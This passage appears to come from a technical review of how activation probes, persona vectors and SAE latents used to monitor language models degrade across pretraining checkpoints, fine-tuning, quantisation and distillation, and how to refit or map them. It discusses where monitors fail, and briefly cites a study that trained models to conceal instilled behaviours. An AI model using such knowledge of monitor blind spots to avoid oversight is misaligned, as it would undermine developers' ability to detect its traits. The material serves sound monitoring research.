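Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used each pretraining vector to steer the finished chat model. The table shows how many points this added to the trait score.

| Vector taken from | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | no vector |
| 84 billion tokens | +3.4 | +4.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
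| 415 billion tokens | +2.1 | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| End of pretraining | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| The chat model itself | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The researchers conclude that persona vectors form early and still work after post-training, which describes their results for sycophancy fairly but those for evil and impoliteness less well. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect, but it was far too small to matter. No impoliteness vector from before 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining, had a significant effect. The researchers also applied the impoliteness vectors from pretraining at 1.5 times the strength of the chat model's own vector, which gave the pretraining vectors an advantage.

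They tested random directions only on pretraining checkpoints, so the smallest effects in the table have no baseline. The results show that the direction at the end of pretraining has something in common with the one in the chat model, but not that a vector from the first 1% of training would be a useful monitor for the finished model.

### How a vector at cosine 0.3 can still work

A unit vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction d is about 0.3d + 0.95u, where u is a unit vector at right angles to d. Steering with it still pushes the model along d, but less strongly. The researchers steered the chat model towards evil with a vector 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. Scaled to that length, the old vector has components of about 0.17 of a typical activation's length along d and 0.52 along u. If only the part along d mattered, the old vector would act like the final one at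 30% strength, plus a large disturbance in an unrelated direction.

The u part may also influence the trait, since several quite different directions can have much the same effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' evil vectors from dialogues and from descriptions had a cosine below 0.5, but on questions in the description format the dialogue vector raised the evil score by 8.8 points, close to the description vector's 11.2. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for steering vectors found by training. For tasks such as teaching a model that "City 12345" means London, repeating the training with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosines to one another.

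Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to how well a vector from an early checkpoint will steer. On the chat model, the earliest sycophancy vector had 66% of the effect of the one from the end of pretraining, while the earliest evil vector had under 1%.

A cosine of 0.3 can be high or low depending on the comparison. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. OLMo-3-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Compared with random vectors, 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the average.

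But this baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. The cosines between pairs of concepts had a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times what random vectors would give. Cosines between random vectors would vary that much only in a space of about 13 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore roughly one standard deviation above the average, and many pairs of different concepts would reach it.

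Comparing the early evil vector with the final vectors for the other three traits would give a better baseline for personas than single-word vectors from another model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do show, in a two-dimensional map of the vectors, that the four traits were already well separated at the earliest checkpoints. This is stronger evidence that the early vectors are specific to their traits than the cosine of 0.3 alone.

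### Two other model families

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, using 15 checkpoints between 210 billion and 15 trillion tokens. Vectors for the traits already existed at the first checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The directions moved less than in OLMo-3, as one would expect if the fastest changes had happened before the first checkpoint.

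Sycophancy and impoliteness vectors transferred better to the Apertus chat model than to OLMo's. Vectors from the end of pretraining added 30 and 29 points, respectively, while those from the first tenth added less than 10. However, the results for single checkpoints are noisy. The sycophancy vector added 31 points when extracted at 1.7 trillion tokens, 0.2 at 2.1 trillion, and 17 at 2.9 trillion. The model's representation of sycophancy probably did not break down and recover in between, so a single extraction is weak evidence about any one checkpoint.

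For evil, by contrast, the vector from the end of pretraining added 14 points in the final base model but only 4.5 in the chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective on the chat model. However, two of the earliest, from 420 and 840 billion tokens, added about 9 points, more than any later one. The researchers applied these two at twice the strength of the later vectors, so the figures don't show whether evil vectors improved or got worse with training.

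*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found much better transfer from the middle of pretraining. The researchers took a truthfulness vector from halfway through the pretraining of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used it to steer the chat version, AmberChat. This raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 37% to 68%, compared with 66% for AmberChat's own vector. AmberChat had only supervised fine-tuning, which may have changed it less than the longer post-training changed OLMo-3. The researchers also searched for the best layer and steering strength, so their result shows what an old vector can do after tuning, which a frozen monitor wouldn't get at each new checkpoint.

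### Harmfulness directions in the same model

In an informal report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. They used difference in means to find these directions for harm in general and for seven categories, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations.

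The directions separated held-out harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, even in the untrained network. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, and harmful prompts use different words. After a language model rewrote the test prompts with other vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained network scored close to chance only on test sets whose harmless prompts kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones. High separability early in training is therefore no evidence that the model has learned a concept of harm.

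The lengths of the directions changed greatly at the very beginning and then settled. The angles between the categories changed most in the first 100,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. Maruyama and Pace compared the general direction across all the checkpoints and found three groups within which it stayed similar: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The largest single shift came between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model. The harmful and harmless activations also moved at the same times, so much of the change seems to affect the whole representation and not just harmfulness.

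They then steered the finished chat model, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent, and rescaling them did not give reliable control. Directions from step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably. Directions from post-training had a much stronger effect. Even slight steering towards harmfulness could greatly increase refusals, but steering the other way reduced them only a little.

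### Why the two OLMo studies seem to disagree

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors form by 0.22% of pretraining, while Maruyama and Pace found usable steering only from about 7%. Much of this difference comes from their definitions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count a vector as formed when it steers the checkpoint it came from, whereas Maruyama and Pace test whether it steers the finished chat model. The results are similar on the chat-model test, where evil vectors from the first 2% of pretraining added less than 4 points to the model's score.

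The directions also encode different things. The EPFL vectors come from the model's own answers in and out of character, so steering with them changes how it behaves. The forum study's directions come from users' requests, and steering the chat model along them makes it refuse, as if it had received a dangerous request. A model could learn to imitate a cruel character long before it learned to recognise dangerous requests from their meaning.

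The EPFL procedure also produces no vector when a model can't write coherent answers in character, whereas subtracting the average activations of two sets of prompts always produces one, even in an untrained network.

The two studies also describe post-training differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that the same direction persists through every stage, but they infer this from steering and report cosine similarities only within pretraining. Their results are compatible with a large rotation. The table shows the effect of steering each later model with the vector from the end of pretraining, as a percentage of the effect of that model's own vector at equal strength.

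| Trait | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| Sycophantic | 24% | 30% | 35% |
| Humorous | 28% | 29% | 13% |

For sycophancy and humour, most of the loss had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Maruyama and Pace also found the largest shift. Both studies may overstate the effect of training at this stage, because chat models process text in a different format, and the change in format alone can rotate a direction.

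### Features that move after their meaning has settled

A direction can rotate and still represent the same thing if the weights that read it rotate with it. The rest of the network then receives the same signal, but a direction frozen at an earlier checkpoint captures only part of it.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's method, SAE-Track, trains a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint and uses it to initialize the autoencoder for the next. Each latent therefore usually keeps its index, so researchers can follow its direction and meaning through training.

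Latents that respond to a single word existed from the beginning, while those for broader concepts formed gradually. The researchers considered a latent formed once the passages that activated it most strongly had a stable meaning. Its direction often kept moving after that, and the directions as a whole settled only late in training. People labeled each latent by reading its strongest examples, so the labels could miss changes in how it responds to weaker ones. The study did not cover traits such as honesty or malice.

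Later work trains shared dictionaries across checkpoints instead of a separate autoencoder for each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains them on two or three Pythia checkpoints and finds that features continue to change from word detectors into more abstract grammatical concepts after the model's accuracy has levelled off. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints. Each feature has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint but a separate direction at each, so its rotation can be measured directly. The same method could show whether value-relevant features keep rotating after their meaning has settled.

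### Where a frozen direction is safest

The first few percent of pretraining is the worst time to extract a direction for later use. Maruyama and Pace also tested frozen directions as detectors. Those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but less well after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both phases. These tests used the original prompts, where vocabulary helps detection, and even the direction from the untrained network scored well at late checkpoints. Later directions also did better in the steering tests, which are stronger evidence.

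Reusing a frozen direction is safer in late pretraining, provided that it is used only within that stage. Reuse is riskiest between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model, and anyone tracking a trait across that transition should refit the direction at several checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo's harmfulness directions stayed close together through DPO and the final reinforcement learning. A frozen direction is probably safest across these stages, although preference optimisation can weaken its effect on behaviour. This evidence comes from three checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, and longer reinforcement learning could rotate the direction further.

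Refitting can also fail. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo's refitted impoliteness vector had no significant effect on the model, perhaps because the model now wrote too few rude answers to build a good vector. The vector from the end of pretraining still added 20 points, though at 1.5 times the strength. When training suppresses a trait, the older direction may work better, so it is worth keeping to compare with the refitted one.

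## Old probes on new checkpoints

Keeping an old direction alongside a refitted one also lets researchers check whether the old one is out of date. This is easiest with probes, because researchers can measure how well a probe separates labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts.

### Comparing frozen and refitted probes

Researchers fit a probe on the starting checkpoint and measure its accuracy on held-out examples, A_0. After an update, they run the same examples through the new checkpoint and apply the unchanged probe, which gives A_frozen. They then fit a new probe on the new checkpoint's activations, with the same procedure and training examples, and measure A_refit. The total loss is

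A_0 − A_frozen = (A_refit − A_frozen) + (A_0 − A_refit).

The difference A_refit − A_frozen is the accuracy that refitting recovers, and it estimates the mismatch between the old probe and the new activations. The loss that remains after refitting, A_0 − A_refit, suggests that the new checkpoint has lost some of the information or no longer encodes it linearly.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen and refitted probes on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Each prompt assigned one-word tasks to several names, added distracting text and asked for one name's task. The probe predicted that task, which is not a value, from the activations at the last token. The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a refitted probe fell to 0.792.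 Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy (0.078 of 0.150).

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this gap does not separate loss due to rotation from loss of information. A frozen probe can fail even if the difference in means has not rotated. Suppose two classes are 2 units apart along the probe's direction, each with a spread of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If training doubles the spread, the AUROC falls to 0.76. If the extra noise also appears along another direction, a refitted probe can subtract it and recover the lost AUROC, so the loss counts as mismatch even though there was no rotation.

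The loss that remains after refitting is also hard to interpret. A linear probe cannot use information that has become non-linear, and a probe fitted on few examples may miss information that is still linear. Conversely, the refitted probe might find a new cue that the update created, which would hide the loss of an old one. The paper also reports elsewhere that a refitted probe showed no detectable trend over the same kind of training run, and it does not reconcile this with the fall to 0.792.

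### A benchmark of stale monitors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes across many kinds of update to two models already trained as assistants, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were logistic probes on the last prompt token, at six layers. Each was trained to detect either harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, or unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar.

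Five of the 12 updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Three were LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, on safety, and on removing personal information from text, and three more were those adapters merged permanently into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. Some forms of quantisation were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe task, update, layer and random subsample of the probe's training data.

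| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Weight and activation quantisation | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation hardly affected the probes, whereas fine-tuning often made them stale. The contrast is large and holds in both models, but the percentages are less precise than the number of combinations suggests, because all 1,680 fine-tuning results in the table come from eight trained adapters, four per model. Merging an adapter barely changes the model's computation, so the merged rows are a check on the LoRA rows and not further evidence. The higher rate for QLoRA can't be compared directly with the LoRA rate,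 because QLoRA was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA row averages over three datasets.

The probe's task mattered almost as much as the type of update.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −13.8 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −8.7 points |
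| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −6.9 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −1.7 points |

The last column gives the share of positive cases that a probe detects at a 5% false positive rate. A small fall in AUROC can therefore mean a noticeably worse monitor. The rates in this table also include quantisation, so they understate the rates for fine-tuning alone. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the rate under fine-tuning alone must be between 82% and 86% for personal information and between 8% and 12% for unsafe requests.

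Duan suggests that the personal-information probe is fragile because it detects a narrow, surface-level feature of the text, which the model may encode along low-variance directions that training easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also changed how the model handles personal information, but this does not fully explain the fragility, because in a smaller set of tests the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including safety training.

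The probe for unsafe requests still worked well after safety training, and Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make its monitor unreliable. But this probe's labels mark whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. Models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so the result is weak evidence that a probe for refusal would also keep working.

Duan also refitted the probe on the updated model in 42 of the combinations. Refitting typically recovered 98% of the loss, so almost all of the loss came from a mismatch between the old probe and the updated model. In the reinforcement-learning case, mismatch accounted for only about half. Probing at the last prompt token may also understate the loss. In 12 combinations with probes on the model's response, the average loss was 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

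#### Predicting and repairing staleness

Before running an updated model, a developer would like to know which probes will no longer work well on it. Duan trained predictors on facts about the update and measurements of the original probe, such as its accuracy and how far apart it placed the two classes. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, alongside the correlation for the best lookup table of average past AUROC losses.

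| Left out of the predictor's training data | Lookup table | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One probe task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them with the predictor would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods would. The test on a new family of updates is easier than it sounds because leaving out LoRA still leaves merged LoRA, which has nearly identical results, in the training data. The gain was smallest for a new model, the case that matters most to a developer who has never tested its own model.

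Repair worked well in this benchmark. Duan tested 216 cases, of which 111 were stale. A map fitted on unlabelled prompts, which translates the new activations back into the old model's space, repaired all 111. The criterion was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or scored above 0.70, and most stale probes already scored above 0.70 before repair. The averages are more convincing, since the repaired probes for personal information scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

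### Probes that survive a large rotation

Full retraining can do less damage to a probe than a small adapter does. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

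Distillation rotated the difference in means between safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, and chat training rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. But the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of prompt, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate benchmark that the probes had not been trained on. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

One reason is that AUROC responds weakly to moderate rotations. Let d′ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores within a class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same spread,

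AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes form two round clouds and training only rotates the line between their centres by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. For 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. A monitor with a fixed false positive rate would suffer more. At 5% false positives, it would go from catching 67% of unsafe prompts to catching 56%.

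The probes did better in the distilled models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a refitted probe. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights and so cannot affect the score. For example, if the difference in means changes from (10, 0) to (10, 6), it turns by 31 degrees, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate still measures a gap of 10. This explanation is tentative, since it rests on four models and the chat models did not show the same pattern.

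Tsatsos also built 38 directions from properties of the prompts unrelated to safety, such as whether they began with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction. In all eight cases, probes refitted on the successors scored higher than the original probes had on the base models, so the loss left after refitting, A_0 − A_refit, was negative. Because the new models separated the prompts better, a small frozen loss could hide some mismatch between the old probe and the new model.

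Two findings limit what the stable AUROC means in practice. First, part of the probes' success comes from the wording of the prompts, which updating the model does not change. On the separate benchmark, the probes beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03. Second, the probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. At their default thresholds, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding requests when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. AUROC does not change if every score rises by the same amount, so it cannot detect this problem.

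### Thirty fine-tuned characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared frozen and refitted truth probes. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B separately to play each of 30 characters, from Charles Darwin to Gandalf, with 300 questions answered in character. They then fitted a new truth probe at layer 30 of each fine-tuned model. The new probes' weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe's, and all the new probes separated true from false statements with 96–97% accuracy.

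The researchers also applied both probes to both models, on 14,400 statements. The table gives the average score over all 30 characters.

| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

After fine-tuning, the score falls by 0.351 on the original probe and by 0.289 on the refitted probe, so the choice of probe hardly affects the measured change. But scoring each model with its own probe would give a fall of 0.715, from −0.891 to −1.606, and more than half of that comes from switching probes. Two logistic probes can have different offsets and scales even at a cosine of 0.97, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable.

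This is good evidence of stability at one layer, after light fine-tuning. The directions moved more at a deeper layer. At layer 56, Sturgeon and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.82 for 15 of the same role-play models, 0.58 for an emergently misaligned model trained on bad medical advice, and 0.40 for models given more thorough character training, which combined preference optimisation with further fine-tuning on self-descriptions. The fair comparison for the misaligned model's 0.58 is the role-play models' 0.82 at the same layer, but Sturgeon and colleagues compare it with 0.97, which comes from a different layer.

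The probe also failed on chat-formatted text at layer 30. The researchers had trained it on plain text, and when they put the statements in a chat format, it separated true from false no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, it reached an AUROC of 0.92. A probe can therefore be stable between checkpoints at a layer where it doesn't work on the text it has to monitor.

#### Direction and scale go out of date separately

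To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, and measured how far fine-tuning moved particular falsehoods towards 1. In the misaligned Llama model, scores for statements that deny historical atrocities rose by 0.29 with a refitted probe and by 0.48 with a frozen one. In a misaligned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, they rose by 0.16 and 0.52. Both probes show the activations moving towards "true", so rotation did not create the result, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the probe.

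Character training gave the opposite pattern. In Llama, the researchers measured how much more the probe score rose for the character's own false beliefs than for other falsehoods on the same topics. The difference was 0.20 with the refitted probe and only 0.04 with the frozen one. It became 0.39 when they kept the frozen probe's direction but recomputed the 0 and 1 points on the trained model. The frozen probe had therefore read low mainly because its scale was out of date. Its direction still picked up the change, even though its cosine with the refitted direction was only 0.40.

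Recomputing those two points requires some true and false statements but no new probe, and is worth trying before a developer discards an old direction. But like Braun's rescaling, it can hide a change that also moves the reference statements.

### When the update changes what the model believes

A frozen probe's accuracy can fall even when the probe is not stale. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents that describe an invented reality. They either trained the assistant model directly or used a method they call grafting, in which they trained its base model and added the resulting weight changes to the assistant. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour the documents had instilled.

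They then tested whether probes fitted on the original assistant could still separate statements about real things from those about fictional ones. These are the AUROC scores, averaged over four instilled behaviours.

| Model tested | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained directly on documents | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grafted | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly, after concealment training | 0.75 | 0.80 |
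| Grafted, after concealment training | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The frozen probes lost less accuracy after grafting, and in Qwen they recovered during later training. So probes don't necessarily become more stale with every update, and a single test after the first stage would have understated their later accuracy on the grafted Qwen model.

However, the models' beliefs had also changed. The original Qwen model gave "real" a probability of 3% when completing a sentence about whether the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real. After direct training on documents that had nothing to do with the film, it gave 53%. A probe that now classifies the company as real may be measuring the model's belief correctly, even though the test counts this as an error. A low score from a frozen probe could therefore mean that the probe is out of date or that the model has become confused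 about what is real.

### Ageing SAE dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an early checkpoint can also become outdated, and its latents may do so faster than a probe. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues that tested an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B on the chat version. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The same transfer worked poorly for an early Gemma model.

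Later work by Galichin and colleagues, also cited there, found that base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7–8% worse in several model families. The features remained relevant but activated in different patterns, which they call feature drift. Quantisation hardly affected the linear probes in Duan's benchmark, but according to Duan's earlier work, it can damage SAE features even when the model predicts text as well as before.

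The SAE's cut-off allows latents to change this much while the activations stay closely aligned. Suppose a latent is active only when the dot product of its weights with the activation exceeds 10, and its value is the excess. A dot product of 10.5 gives a value of 0.5. If training lowers the dot product by 2%, the value falls to 0.29, a loss of 42%. If it falls by 5%, the latent switches off. The output of a linear probe with the same weights and no cut-off would fall by only 2% or 5%.

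Such changes can also occur when activations are highly similar. Two activations of length 100 with a cosine of 0.99 are still about 14 units apart, which may be more than the value of many individual latents. The reconstruction can remain good because weakly active latents contribute little to it and other latents can compensate for them. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular latent, such as one for deception, still activates on the same text. Researchers who track a latent through training should also report its dot product before the cut-off is applied, which shows whether it has fallen far below the cut-off or only slightly.

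### What separates stable probes from stale ones

Old probes are most reliably stable when the activations have hardly moved. A linear probe's score can change by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance the activation has moved. This probably helps probes on quantised models, and it helped in a preliminary run by Tsatsos on three or four models trained only by reinforcement learning. Their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Reinforcement learning is not always safe, since the frozen probe discussed earlier fell to 0.714, so measuring how far the activations have moved is more informative than knowing the training method.

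Probes can also keep working when activations move a lot, as they did in the distilled models, whose activations had average cosine similarities of only 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models. What the probe detects seems to matter more than how far the activations move. The probe that held up best in Duan's benchmark and the probes that still worked after distillation were all trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. Much of the evidence for stability therefore concerns one broad distinction in one dataset. Probes for narrower properties, such as the presence of personal information, went stale after far less training.

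All these comparisons assume that training did not use the probe as a target. If it did, the frozen probe is no longer independent evidence about the model.

Checking whether a probe for harmful prompts has gone stale takes little work. A developer can rerun the original test prompts through each new checkpoint and reuse the labels, because an update does not change whether a prompt is harmful. Labels for honesty, sycophancy or belief depend on what the model does or represents, both of which an update can change. For those traits, the developer has to label the new model's own behaviour to make a valid comparison between a frozen and a refitted probe.

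## Putting checkpoints on a common scale

If researchers could use unlabelled text to measure how an update moved a model's activations, they could move the old direction to match instead of labelling the model's answers again at every checkpoint. The right way to move the direction depends on whether they want to steer the model with it or read a score from it.

### Two rules for moving a direction

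Suppose an update replaces every activation h at one layer with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and the later layers adjust so that the model behaves exactly as before. Steering adds a vector v to an activation. Since A(h + v) = Ah + Av, adding Av to the new activation has the same effect as adding v to the old one.

A readout w, such as a probe's weights, has to give the same score as before. Its replacement w′ must therefore satisfy w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h, which gives

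w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw,

the inverse transpose of A times w.

If A = diag(2, 1), the update doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. When v and w are both (1, 1), the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the readout becomes (0.5, 1). The angle between them grows from 0 to 37 degrees, a cosine of 0.8. The table gives the scores of two activations, (1, 3) and (2.5, 1), which the update turns into (2, 3) and (5, 1).

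| Reading | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update, with (1, 1) | 4 | 3.5 |
| After, with the moved readout (0.5, 1) | 4 | 3.5 |
| After, with the frozen vector (1, 1) | 5 | 6 |
| After, with the moved steering vector (2, 1) | 7 | 11 |

Only the moved readout preserves the scores. The other two vectors reverse the order of the activations, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

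This affects the refitted readings in many studies. A difference in means follows the steering rule, because the two means become Aμ₁ and Aμ₀. Researchers who refit it and then project activations onto it are using a steering vector as a readout, as in the last row of the table. Fisher's discriminant, which divides the difference in means by the covariance Σ within each group, follows the probe rule when refitted:

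(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AΔμ = (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ.

This is a good reason to report a probe alongside the difference in means.

The two rules agree for every vector only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning A is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. If A = sR, where R is a rotation, the steering vector becomes sRv and the readout becomes Rw/s, which differ in length but point the same way. If A stretches some axes more than others, the rules agree only for special vectors, such as (1, 0) in the example. The disagreement is small when the stretching is small. With A = diag(1.1, 1), the two versions of (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.995.

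An update may also add a constant vector b to every activation. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so b cancels out of it, but b shifts every probe score by w′·b. The probe can then rank examples as well as before but have the wrong threshold, much as Tsatsos found in distilled models.

### Both rules tested between models

Sadeghi and Becker tested the two rules between their three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. A map between models of different widths has no inverse, so they fitted a separate map in each direction. If h_A ≈ M·h_B + b, then w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so a probe w for model A becomes the probe Mᵀw for model B, where M is the map from B to A. They fitted the maps by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries) on 12,800 passages of encyclopaedia text, without labels for truthfulness or sentiment.

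The table compares each moved direction with the target model's own. For reading, it gives the moved probe's AUROC above 0.5 as a share of the target probe's. For steering, it gives the moved direction's effect as a share of the target direction's, when both disturb neutral text equally.

| Use | With the correct rule | With the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in Gemma | 86–91% | −10% to 17% |
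| Reading in Llama or Qwen | 81–91% | 62–87% |
| Steering in any of the three | 44–93% | −13% to 85% |

The correct rule did better in every pair of models, for both concepts. The contrast is clearest for Gemma's difference-in-means vector for truthfulness, which hardly detects truthfulness in Gemma itself (AUROC 0.596). When moved to Llama and Qwen with the steering rule, it still had 62% and 69% of the effect of those models' own vectors, but with the probe rule it had no useful effect.

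The percentages for reading overstate performance, because an AUROC near its maximum falls slowly as the groups move closer together. The moved probes kept 65–79% of the separation between groups. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because they share three models. But they confirm that the choice of rule matters in practice, at least between models that differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do.

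### Fitting a map or a rotation

To fit a map between checkpoints, researchers run the same texts through both and find the M and b that best predict the old activations from the new ones. They can then apply the old probe to M·h_k + b, which is equivalent to moving the probe by the probe rule. Duan repaired stale probes this way, which is direct evidence that the approach works after light fine-tuning.

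A more restrictive choice is a rotation, which researchers can find with orthogonal Procrustes analysis. They subtract each checkpoint's average activation, compute the cross-covariance between the two sets of activations, and factor it as USVᵀ. The best rotation is UVᵀ. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters, compared with 16.8 million for a general linear map. With a rotation, researchers also don't have to choose which rule to use.

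For reading, Sadeghi and Becker found that rotations between unrelated models worked about as well as general maps in 10 of 12 pairs. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with a rotation and 86% and 91% with a general map. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with rotated vectors. Their results suggest that a rotation is a sensible first choice between checkpoints of one model, but that is an extrapolation.

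### Stitching two models together

A map can have a small average error and still lose information that the network uses. Model stitching tests for this by running one model up to a chosen layer, mapping its activation into a second model, and running the second model's remaining layers to produce the prediction.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched smaller and larger models from the same family. (This is not the group that developed persona vectors.) For activations a and b of the same token in the two models, they trained a map U upwards and a map D downwards together, minimising

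‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + α(‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + ‖U(D(b)) − b‖²).

The terms multiplied by α push the two maps towards being inverses of each other. The table shows the stitched models' loss when predicting text (lower is better).

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller into larger | Smaller to larger and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.53 |

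In GPT-2, the stitched model was about as good as the smaller model alone, so the map lost almost nothing that the smaller model had computed. In Gemma, the stitched model was much worse than either model, yet mapping the small Gemma's activations up with U and back down with D raised the loss by less than 1%. A successful round trip is therefore no evidence that a map translates correctly, since U and D can undo each other's errors. For two stitched checkpoints, a better test is to compare the one-way loss with the weaker checkpoint's own loss.

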